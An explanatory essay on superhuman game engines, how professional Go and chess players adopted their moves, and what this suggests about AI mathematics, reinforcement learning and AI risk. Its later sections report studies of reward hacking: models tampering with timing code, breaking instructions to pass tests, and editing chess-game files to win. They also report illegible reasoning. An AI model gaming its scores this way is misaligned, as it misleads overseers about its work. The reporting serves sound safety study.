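Libratus benefited from departing from human conventions because its opponents could not exploit an unfamiliar strategy that was sound. Pluribus probably benefited too, even though six-player poker has no such guarantee. Poker players mostly compete for the same chips and the rules forbid them to team up, so a player loses little by being hard to understand. In seven-player Diplomacy, DORA needed help from other players and did not get it because its play was hard to understand.

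A program can also depart from convention in one part of its play and follow it in another. One of the Diplomacy experts said that Diplodocus-Low made moves that were stronger than a human's but that you wouldn't expect a human to make, and praised it for signalling alliances in very human ways. Another thought it was weak and cooperated poorly, so it's unclear how well it combined the two. But if the first expert is right, the program divided its play sensibly, using unusual tactics where only the result mattered and familiar signals where another player had to understand them.

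## How professional players changed after strong engines appeared

Human players have also changed since 2016. If professionals adopt engines' moves, the human baseline changes, and a move that few people would have played in 2016 may be ordinary now.

The early 3-3 invasion, which surprised players in AlphaGo's games, is a clear example of this change. In early 2024, Asia Business Daily's column *Go's 'SamSam'* (after the Korean name for the point) described it as a former taboo that beginners readily played but players with some skill avoided. A model of beginners would therefore probably have assigned the move low surprisal all along, whereas a model of professionals would have assigned it high surprisal in 2015 and much lower surprisal today.

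This change in professional play can distort comparisons between engines. A researcher who compared AlphaGo with professionals from 2015, and today's KataGo with today's professionals, might conclude that engines had become more humanlike when people had instead become more like engines. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing every version with the same players, using games from 2011 to 2015.

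### Better moves after 2016

Shin and colleagues measured how professional Go changed, using more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. They took only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they had KataGo examine about 10,000 continuations, then compared the human's choice with KataGo's own:

Decision Quality Index = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the human's move)

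If KataGo puts the winning chance at 52 per cent after its own move and 49 per cent after the human's, the index is 97. The second measure depends on how early a game reaches its first novel move:

Novelty Index = 60 − number of the first novel move

A game that becomes unprecedented at move 10 scores 50, and one that does so at move 15 scores 45.

Decision quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose. Novelty had been declining gradually as the database grew, but it rose sharply after 2016.

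Shin and colleagues also compared the quality of novel moves with that of all other moves. The table shows the results in percentage points of winning chance, with the quality of other moves before 2016 set to zero.

| Type of move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First novel move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves improved more than other moves, and the gap between the two shrank from 0.61 points to 0.09. By these figures, novel moves were still slightly worse on average, although Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that they had come to contribute more to decision quality than known moves.

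The evidence is thin for the suggestion in the study's title that AI improved human decisions by increasing novelty. Each game has only one first novel move, so these moves make up about 1 in 60 of all moves and directly account for only about 3 per cent of the improvement. This calculation leaves out any indirect benefit, since a new move may also lead to positions where good moves are easier to find. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that novelty caused the improvement.

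### Memorising and understanding

Memorising engine moves does not seem to explain the improvement in professional play on its own. When Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of those in the data, the remaining moves still showed a similar rise in quality after 2016. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although by that stage almost every game has reached a position that is not in the database. Players also improved in the moves they made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line.

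To test whether the rise in novelty came from players copying AI, the researchers added 600,000 moves from KataGo-style self-play to the database, as if people had played them before 2016. Human moves that copied those sequences would then no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but players could still have memorised a good deal. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could still be its second choice, or the first choice of another program that the player had studied. The 600,000 moves make up only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, far fewer than professionals as a group could have looked at with their own programs. The improvement after move 20 is better evidence that players learned something general, since they could rarely have seen those exact positions before.

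The index also depends on KataGo's evaluations, so players who adopted the moves KataGo rates highly would score better even where those moves made no difference to the result. This is probably a small problem in the opening, where KataGo is much stronger than people, but a different measure showing the same improvement would be reassuring.

### The release of a public Go program

In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) used a more specific date, February 2017, and a different engine, the Go program Leela (not the chess engine of the same name). Professionals couldn't train with AlphaGo because DeepMind never released it, but an update to Leela that month gave them a public program that the researchers consider at least as strong as the best humans. The updated program showed the winning chance of each move it suggested.

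One study compared the first 30 moves of 25,033 professional games from 2015 to 2019 with the choices of the Go engine Leela Zero. Before strong engines were released, a professional's move gave a winning chance that was on average 2.47 percentage points lower than the engine's move. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or roughly 30 per cent. Players also made fewer large errors, and the worst mistake in a typical game lowered the winning chance by 4 to 7 percentage points less than before.

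Move quality had been fairly stable until the release, which suggests that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 did not by itself teach professionals much. But AlphaGo Master played 60 online games against top professionals in January 2017, only weeks before Leela's update, and some of the improvement could have come from studying those games.

Comparing countries helps rule out causes unrelated to AI. Interest in Go programs was much greater in China and South Korea than in Japan. Players in all three countries made moves of similar quality before the release, but afterwards Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players. Because Japanese professionals also used the programs, this difference probably understates the full effect.

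Players younger than 28 gained the most. Their moves improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than those of older players, and their chance of winning rose by about 3 percentage points. The increase in winning matters because it is measured from game results rather than an engine's evaluations.

The improvement was largest in the opening. Choi and colleagues found that younger players gained 0.21 points per move more than older ones over the first 30 moves, but only 0.05 more over the first 180. These figures imply an extra gain of only about 0.02 points per move between moves 31 and 180. One explanation they give is that a professional who plays 100 practice games against an engine will see similar openings again and again, but will probably meet any particular middlegame position only once.

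Engines have changed human play most in the opening, where their moves are easiest to study. An engine's openings would probably look much more human compared with those of today's professionals than with those of professionals from 2015, but its later moves might look nearly as unusual in both comparisons.

### Fewer corner patterns

As professional players improved, their play became less varied. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied corner sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board. They used only the first quarter in each game where such a sequence occurred, because stones already on the board influence later sequences.

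Alongside the shares of the most popular patterns, they calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is:

HHI = sum over all patterns of (share of games)²

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally common patterns that would produce the same concentration. For example, an index of 0.05 corresponds to 20 patterns used equally often.

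| Measure | Before February 2017 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most popular pattern of the AI era | Almost 0% | Up to 18.7% |
| Combined share of the year's top four patterns | 8–13% | Up to 37% |
| HHI | About 0.005 | About 0.05 |
| Equivalent number of equally common patterns | 200 | 20 |

The new favourites were better balanced, with neither side losing much winning chance at any step, which supports the idea that professionals copied them for good reason. The most popular pattern had a share of 18.7 per cent, which gives the whole eight-move sequence a surprisal of only 2.4 bits. Under a model of professionals from 2015, the same sequence would have been extremely unlikely.

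The highest-ranked players changed most. The ten leading patterns of 2021 made up 66.8 per cent of the patterns used by the top tenth of professionals, up from 4.0 per cent in 2003, and 52.6 per cent of those used by the bottom tenth, up from 2.5 per cent. The programs' choices come without explanations, and Choi and colleagues think stronger players are better able to work out why a move is good. The strongest players may also spend more time preparing, or face opponents who more reliably punish a slightly inferior opening.

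The strongest players, who are the fairest comparison for a superhuman engine, are therefore also the ones who have copied engines most.

### More novelty and less variety

Professionals now reach unprecedented positions earlier in the game, yet choose from fewer corner patterns. Both can be true because the measures use different comparisons. The Novelty Index compares a game with every earlier game since 1950, while the measures of concentration compare it with other games from the same year. If everyone abandons the old openings for the same new one, their games become less like past games and more like each other.

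As a rough illustration with invented figures, if players choose equally among a few continuations at every move, we can count how many moves it takes before the possible sequences outnumber the earlier games with that opening.

| Opening | Earlier games | Continuations at each move | Moves until the sequence is probably new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 10,000 | 3 | About 8 |
| New, soon after it appears | 100 | 2 | About 7 |
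| The same new opening, years later | 10,000 | 2 | About 13 |

The new opening gives players fewer continuations, but at first they reach a new sequence sooner because few people have played the opening. As games with it accumulate, they reach one later instead. If this is the main explanation, the rise in novelty should fade unless professionals keep finding new openings. Both studies end in 2021, too early to test this.

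A Go game can consist of stock sequences and still be new as a whole, because the board has four corners. Even if professionals used only three patterns in each corner, there would be 81 combinations, and many more counting the order of play.

The loss of variety may also be limited to the opening. In the 2025 study, professionals spent less time than before on standard patterns and more on the later stages, where they can't rely on preparation. Neither study measured whether professionals' middlegames had also become more alike.

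### Professional Go in 2026

Players' accounts fit these measurements fairly well. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) reports that professionals train to reproduce an engine's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasons for them, and that competing without AI is now essentially impossible. It adds that some people think the game has lost its creativity, while others still see room for human invention.

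Lee Sedol says that he learned Go as an art and that copying moves from an "answer key" is no longer art. His remarks come from a February 2026 MIT Technology Review feature by Michelle Kim, quoted in *Article* (Matovic, 2026), a thread on a computer chess forum. In the same feature, Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go, says top players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind the engines' moves. One professional describes learning from AI as developing an intuition more than reasoning through each move.

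That would explain how players could improve in positions they had never seen, even though they couldn't say what they had learned. It would also make them poor judges of which features of an engine's play are essential and which are by-products of how the engine was trained.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, has a nickname that puts his surname into the Chinese term for artificial intelligence. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋"人机大战"开打* (2026), he spends more than ten hours a day with AI, and his moves match its suggestions 37.5 per cent of the time, against an average of 28.5 per cent. The newspaper gives no method for these figures, which could depend heavily on the engine, the length of its search and the moves included. Shin and colleagues found a match rate of about 40 per cent for professionals, most of whom had played before strong engines existed. The nine-point difference between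 Shin Jin-seo and the average is more informative than either of the newspaper's two figures alone, if both come from the same calculation.

Even that difference doesn't show how much Shin Jin-seo copied from KataGo. Carlson's results for professionals in 2014 and 2015 suggest that stronger players choose more of an engine's moves even when they haven't studied it. So Shin would probably match KataGo more often than his rivals even if none of them had ever used it.

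It is also unclear whether engines have made professionals more equal. Kim's feature reports that AI has narrowed the gap between players by helping everyone perfect their openings, and has greatly improved training for women, who had long been at a disadvantage. But Lantz, in *go lives*, considers Shin Jin-seo more dominant in Go than Magnus Carlsen is in chess. Both could be right if players now reach the middlegame on more equal terms but the strongest still win from there.

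Lee compared the gap between his ability and Shin Jin-seo's to that between heaven and earth, according to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*. He said Go had shown how quickly people improve as they learn from AI. Lee, a retired champion, may be modest about his own play, but his judgement is consistent with the measured rise in quality.

### Chess and backgammon

The influence of engines is harder to isolate in chess than in Go. Go professionals went from having no useful program to having a superhuman one within about a year, while chess engines improved gradually over decades. Chess professionals had already been preparing with strong engines for years when AlphaZero appeared in 2017, so simply comparing games from before and after that year would miss most of the change.

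Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixture of Masters* that many chess professionals have warned of increasingly uniform play. They also surveyed expert players at 18 universities in 10 countries and say the answers support this concern. These opinions are much weaker evidence of a trend than the counts of corner patterns in Go. They also note that the styles of elite players largely overlap. Engines may be partly responsible, but strong players would tend to choose the same move anyway when one move is clearly best.

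Preparation with engines can also lead chess players to avoid an engine's first choice. Suppose the best move in an opening gives White an expected score of 55 per cent and the third-best gives 54. If the opponent has memorised the correct replies to the best move, that move might score only 52 per cent in practice, making the third-best move the better choice. Even if a player used an engine to find the third-best move, it would count as a mismatch, so match rates can understate how much engines influence professionals.

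This incentive limits convergence because a sound alternative becomes more valuable as more players learn the same line. Go players have the same incentive, but the corner patterns suggest that it was too weak to preserve their earlier variety, at least up to 2021.

Backgammon players had learned from a program more than 20 years before AlphaGo. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed TD-Gammon, which trained by playing against itself. With certain opening rolls, such as a 4 and a 1, experts usually moved a single piece to an important point, risking its capture for the chance to secure the point next turn. TD-Gammon rated separating the two pieces furthest from home as the better move. Further analysis supported this, and experts changed how they played these rolls.

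As with the 3-3 invasion, the program's choice looked odd mainly because people had settled on a different convention. The new play was easy to learn once they had a reason to reconsider that convention. Poker professionals likewise adopted overbets and mixed strategies with the help of solvers, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts seemed to learn some of them from a few examples.

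### What people adopt and what they leave

Professionals' adoption of the engines' unusual moves is good evidence that many of those moves were sound. Professionals risk prize money and rankings on them, and younger players in particular won more often after they could train with engines. Adoption also shows that people could understand these moves well enough to use them. If the moves had worked only when a program calculated every reply, people who copied them would probably have done worse.

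But people adopt engine moves that programs rate highly, that come up often enough to be worth studying, and that players can follow up successfully. The adopted moves are therefore a selected sample, like the famous ones, and we can infer little from their quality about the moves people didn't adopt.

When professionals copy an engine's move, that doesn't prove the move is better than the alternatives. If they had all studied the same AlphaZero training run, they might all have switched to its most frequent reply in the Ruy Lopez without gaining anything. Some of the convergence in Go may have happened this way, but the new corner patterns are more balanced than the old ones, which suggests that much of it did not.

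Engines can still surprise the people who study them most. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo said that KataGo's third move in their first handicap game was completely unexpected, made all his preparation worthless and left him wanting to start again. Yet 羊城晚报 reports that he made no mistakes in the opening. His lead shrank gradually until a slip at move 90 gave KataGo a chance. The surprise seems to have upset him more than it damaged his position, so his loss doesn't show that the move was especially strong.

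Shin Jin-seo won the second game with a long, known corner pattern that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won by 4.5 points after 299 moves, then took the deciding game by 11.5, as 강 reports. Memorised play was useful against a stronger opponent that had given him a head start, because it kept the game predictable.

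Engine moves that professionals haven't adopted could be too difficult for people to follow up, no better than the usual ones, or bad. KataGo defended ring-shaped groups poorly, for example, and professionals had no reason to copy that.

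## Whether the pattern holds outside closed games

Board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of them. These three features may explain how programs found good moves that people had overlooked. Professionals could trust an engine's strange moves because its way of choosing moves had been tested in all those games. Few other tasks allow such testing.

One feature of closed games is a fixed set of actions. The rules of Go define every legal move, so AlphaGo only had to rate Move 37 above the alternatives, not invent it. In chemistry, the best next experiment may be one that nobody has thought of.

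Another is an exact objective. If an odd move wins more games, training can reinforce it without anyone having to approve of it.

The games can also be simulated quickly and perfectly, so a program can run millions of trials to find the few odd moves that are good. A drug company could not test odd compounds at the same rate because it would not have enough patients.

| Task | Closed set of actions | Exact objective | Cheap, perfect simulation |
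|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs and algorithms | No, ideas are open | Yes, for a precisely stated problem | For checking a finished proof |
| Language models trained on checkable problems | No | For the answer, not the reasoning | For checking answers |
| Simulated tasks with a flawed score | Usually | No | Yes, within the simulator |
| Open-ended research | No | No | Rarely |

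### Old and new ideas in AI mathematics

AI systems solved many well-known problems in mathematics and computer science in 2026. Nobody has built a model that estimates how likely a human mathematician is to have a particular idea, so we can't calculate the surprisal of these solutions. The best available evidence is what specialists said after reading them.

One of the clearest accounts concerns how fast computers can solve two problems. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the classical methods take about n³ steps. After decades without an improvement in either exponent, many researchers had adopted the hypothesis that none was possible.

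Claude, a language model from Anthropic, found an algorithm that refuted both hypotheses. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and extended the algorithm, giving exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

The main ingredients of Claude's algorithm are about 45 years old. Known methods reduce both problems to multiplying two long, thin matrices (tables of numbers) when only some entries of the result matter. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a fast way to multiply such matrices, using an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage had published the year before. Coppersmith's method splits the calculation repeatedly, like a branching tree, until only simple multiplications remain. Claude's algorithm follows a branch only if it leads to an entry that matters. This saves work because, with Schönhage's identity, many entries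 share the same multiplications.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. As with AlphaGo's early 3-3 invasion, experts knew the basic idea but not how to make it work. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared in the same month and cites the same papers by Schönhage and Coppersmith, so the idea can't have been very hard to follow.

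Claude found the algorithm while working on a different task, checking and improving some cryptographic constructions for an Anthropic employee. It did so in a session of 16 million output tokens (words or parts of words) with no human input. Few people would spend that much effort on a side problem, so persistence may explain the discovery just as well as any unusual way of thinking does.

The objective also affects what these algorithms look like. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 cuts the number of steps by only about 1.6 per cent, and the enormous fixed overhead hidden in the formula would far outweigh that. *What AI math is like* (2026) describes most recent AI algorithms as "galactic", meaning faster only on impractically large inputs. An engineer might find them bizarre, but the goal was to lower the exponent, not to write a useful program. The longest endgame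 wins look strange for a similar reason.

### Surprising results and strange methods

In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that people widely believed n log n was the best possible. He calls the new bound "utterly ridiculous" and notes that most of the other results in the release were at least supposed to be true. He also praises the model's "brilliant ideas" and its perseverance.

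Harvey is astonished mainly by the result, so we can't use his astonishment to judge how strange the method is. People can believe a result is impossible and then find every step of its proof familiar.

The same release included a faster Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives its running time as roughly n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a million inputs, that would save about one step in three trillion, ignoring fixed costs. According to *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026), OpenAI showed in November that the minimum number of steps in a standard theoretical model is about n × √(log n). In that model, a more capable system can't reduce the number of steps much below that, just as a chess program can't improve on perfect play.

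The best evidence for alien methods is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than a standard technique does. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career trying to prove it, read the paper on the evening of its release. In messages published by her husband, Aaronson, she says the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, and calls it "alien craziness".

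Some of her complaints were about the writing. She said that the paper had irrelevant citations, that it invoked earlier work without explaining why it applied, and that nobody could read it without AI help. She still thought a proof using a more natural code might exist. If one does, the model's strange choice was one of several that worked, like an odd move in a Go position with many good moves.

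In November, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI each proved, on the same day, that VP and VNP are different. This implies that the permanent is much harder to calculate than the determinant, a very similar formula from school algebra. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says that the two proofs look similar. Both begin with a difficult compression step and end with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme developed to answer a closely related question. The systems therefore finished with a familiar technique but did not use the approach people had worked on most.

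Two companies' systems arrived at similar proofs, but two training runs of AlphaZero could settle on different replies in the Ruy Lopez. There may be few ways to prove the result, whereas chess has many sound openings. The companies' models may also have learned from much the same human mathematics.

Some accounts of other AI proofs also emphasize their use of known techniques. *A Discovery by Accident?*, a newsletter article about an AI proof in number theory, says that every technique in the proof predates it. The proof can still be original, since people make most of their own discoveries by combining known techniques. For the same reason, its reliance on old techniques is only weak evidence that the AI's style differs from that of people.

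### Proofs that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

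Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the AI proof may be mathematics' Move 37 moment. He means that AI has overtaken people at mathematics, which is a claim about strength. The proof is millions of lines long, but that is little evidence about its style, because formal proofs spell out details that mathematicians leave out, and a few clear ideas could be buried in them. Nobody can judge how human the ideas are until people have extracted and reconstructed them, which Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects to take years.

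AI had earlier proved a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the relevant numbers can be from where Riemann predicted. Human experts had unpacked that proof by mid-October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

The exact check lets a system keep ideas that no person has approved, as winning does in Go. Aaronson notes that several AI results without Lean certificates had to be retracted, but no results with certificates were. The check also affects which results we see. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complains that OpenAI disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He says the results could be a step towards general AI or come from exploiting a domain where a computer can verify the answers.

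The published proofs, like the famous Go moves, are a selected sample. They solve problems that people had been unable to solve, so ordinary approaches had usually failed already. Even a system that thought exactly like a good mathematician would look somewhat unusual if we saw only its successes on such problems. A fairer test would give successive models the same problems, including ones that people have solved, and ask specialists to compare the methods without knowing who or what produced them.

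### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

A language model first learns to continue text, most of it written by people. The result, which researchers call the base model, is therefore a kind of human prior. Developers then often train it by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the ones that reached the right answer more likely. We can ask how far this reinforcement moves the model away from the human prior.

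Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. They allowed each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

chance of solving the problem in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, with these invented success rates:

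| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but it has lost a solution that the base model could find occasionally. Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in real models. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training continued. AlphaZero's opening policy also narrowed as it improved, though it had started from random play.

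A likely reason is that training can only reinforce solutions that the model writes. A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 0.16 per cent chance of appearing in 16 attempts. A Go search has the same problem with moves it never visits. The usual remedy is to add random noise, but this is harder with language because one random word can ruin a long solution.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did introduce new patterns of reasoning. But those patterns came from the stronger model, so the finding doesn't explain how that model acquired them.

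Other researchers replied that the training had been too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They penalised the model for departing from a reference version of itself, but periodically replaced the reference with a more recent version so that the model could keep moving away from its starting point. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed on no matter how many attempts it had.

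That result is hard to interpret, because failing many times doesn't show that success is impossible. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 77 per cent of the time. But the difference between impossible and very unlikely may not matter much in practice. If training raises the probability of a solution from one in a million to one in two, most people would call that a new ability. AlphaGo's policy also gave Move 37 a small probability.

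*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if it follows a curriculum, which typically means practising on easier problems before harder ones. This could solve the sampling problem because a method that almost never appears on a hard problem may appear often enough on an easier one for training to reinforce it. The model can then apply the method to the hard problem.

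The mathematical discoveries of 2026 also make it hard to believe that language models are limited to what a base model would write in a few hundred attempts. But Claude's session on 3SUM was long enough for it to try ideas and abandon them, so these discoveries show what a model can do with a lot of searching and leave open how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning that stops looking like English

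Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this text sometimes drifts from ordinary language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of written reasoning. It became much better at mathematics, but its working was hard to read and mixed languages. When the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

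This resembles the experiments with human-like search, where a moderately strong program played almost as well when it stayed close to human habits. Training rewards right answers but not readable working, so it does nothing to preserve good English.

Reasoning models vary in how far their writing drifts from what humans can read. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that most sometimes wrote passages neither people nor other models could follow, then gave readable answers. The Claude models were an exception, so strong reasoning doesn't require illegible text.

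It is less clear whether the illegible text helps. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent. But when the model answered the same question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were no more accurate than the others. Some of the illegible text may help the model answer, while the rest may be an accident of training. In either case, a model could describe a standard textbook method in gibberish, so strange wording doesn't show that the ideas behind it are strange.

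### When the score is wrong

In Go, a program that scores better by playing strangely has found better moves. But if the score only roughly measures what people want, an unusual action may raise the score without giving people more of what they want.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings, including traffic control and a video game, using nine scores that were plausible but flawed. They varied the agents' capability, for example by using larger networks or training for longer, and measured performance on both the flawed score and the intended one. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did better on the flawed score and worse on the intended one.

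In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. It was scored on average speed, but the researchers wanted short journeys. Less capable agents helped cars to merge. More capable ones blocked the slip road, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast while the cars behind the blockage stood still. The change was sudden, so watching only the weaker agents would have given little warning.

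Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows as a language model moves away from its starting policy. They used one automatic judge to stand in for people's real preferences and trained weaker judges to imitate it. The language model wrote n answers, and a weaker judge picked its favourite. The real score followed a simple curve:

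real score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the judge. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the real score peaks when the judge picks from about 150 answers. It falls back to its starting level at about 24 million answers, while the weaker judge's score keeps rising.

Moving further from the starting policy therefore improves the result at first and then makes it worse. With an exact judge, β would be zero and a longer search would keep improving the result. Gao and colleagues found that more optimisation led to more exploitation of the weaker judge, but that larger language models did not exploit it noticeably more than smaller ones.

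Evidence from models that write code and use computers is also mixed. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30 per cent of attempts on one set of research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed its program. On a broader set of tasks, it cheated in less than 1 per cent of attempts. Finding such loopholes takes opportunity as well as skill, and METR thinks o3 cheated more on the research tasks partly because it could see their full scoring code.

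In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. Stronger models generally cheated more often. But Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) that its new models were 65 per cent less likely than their weaker predecessor to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. Developers can evidently make a model both more capable and less likely to cheat.

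All three comparisons involve models from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The comparisons suggest that more capable models can find more loopholes, but that training strongly affects whether they use them. A low rate of cheating might also mean that a model is better at hiding it, which makes the most capable models the hardest to assess.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Palisade Research (2025) told language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models tampered with the files that recorded the position instead of trying to win by legal moves. The newer reasoning models sometimes did this unprompted, while older models generally needed a hint that normal play wouldn't work.

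AlphaZero could not have cheated this way, because its only actions were legal chess moves. The language models could run any command on the computer, so their task was not closed, and the instruction to win did not specify everything the researchers meant by winning. The cheating also wasn't a sign of strength at chess, since a model that could beat the engine fairly would have had less reason to cheat.

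### Research without a scoreboard

Open-ended research lacks all three features of board games. Nobody can list all the possible ideas, say exactly what makes a finding important, or test every idea with little effort.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

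Relying on a first attempt is like a game program playing its policy's top-ranked move without search, which made AlphaGo Zero far weaker. A research model might improve if its developers made it produce many ideas and choose between them.

But searching helps only if the system can recognise a better option. A model that prefers its own work to better human work has a poor value estimate. If it writes ten research plans and one is excellent, a perfect judge would always choose that plan. A judge that can't tell them apart would choose it one time in ten, which is no better than using the first plan. A biased judge could do even worse by consistently choosing the plan that looks most familiar.

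This could explain why AI can make surprising discoveries in mathematics but still produce conventional research elsewhere. A proof checker will accept a strange idea if the proof is valid, but a research model has to rely on its own judgement of what is interesting, much of which it learned from human writing.

The comparison is imperfect because the best-known mathematical results came from unreleased models, at least one of which worked for a very long time on a single task. Epoch AI's tasks may have received less effort. Scores also varied considerably between models with similar benchmark results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against Epoch AI's standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on the group's benchmark index.

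Six recent models also show no trend. Testing whether stronger models propose less conventional research would require giving the same open questions to several generations of models and to human researchers. Experts would then rate the originality and quality of the proposals separately, because a model that scored higher only on originality might just be adding noise.

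## Unusual means and extreme outcomes in arguments about AI risk

People who cite AlphaGo as a warning usually have a longer argument in mind:

1. A stronger search finds options that score better on the system's goal.
2. People would often not have considered those options.
3. The goals that people give AI systems leave out things they care about.
4. Stronger systems will therefore reach outcomes that people would reject.

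Evidence from games supports the first step well. Programs win more often with longer searches and better networks, although KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups shows that a very strong program can still miss something simple. The evidence for the second step is mixed. Programs found some good moves that experts had dismissed, but the rate at which they chose the same moves as human players mostly did not fall as they got stronger.

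People may also have considered a better-scoring move and decided against it. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned by playing itself and so assumes perfect play, whereas people expect their opponents to make mistakes. In a drawn position, a human may complicate the game in the hope of an error, or choose a slightly worse move because it is harder to go wrong afterwards. Match rates and surprisal can't show whether people rejected a move for such reasons or never thought of it, and only moves that nobody thought of support the argument.

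Games provide almost no evidence for the third step, because winning is what the designers want. AlphaGo's goal left out the margin of victory, so AlphaGo gave up points when it was ahead, but nobody cared about those points.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps alone. Even if a goal omits something important and the best-scoring option is very strange, that option might not affect what was omitted. The argument also depends on the assumptions that pursuing the goal harder tends to damage what the goal leaves out, and that the system has enough power to do the damage. Games provide little evidence about the first assumption and none about a program's power beyond the board.

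### Four combinations

Move 37 was an unusual way to reach an ordinary result. Means and outcomes can vary independently, as in this invented example of a fishing company that asks an AI system to increase its catch.

| | Ordinary outcome | Extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Typical means | Send boats to the usual grounds at better times and catch a tenth more | Send ten times as many boats with ordinary nets until hardly any fish are left |
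| Atypical means | Attract shoals with recorded sounds and catch a tenth more | Drain the bay and collect everything on the bottom |

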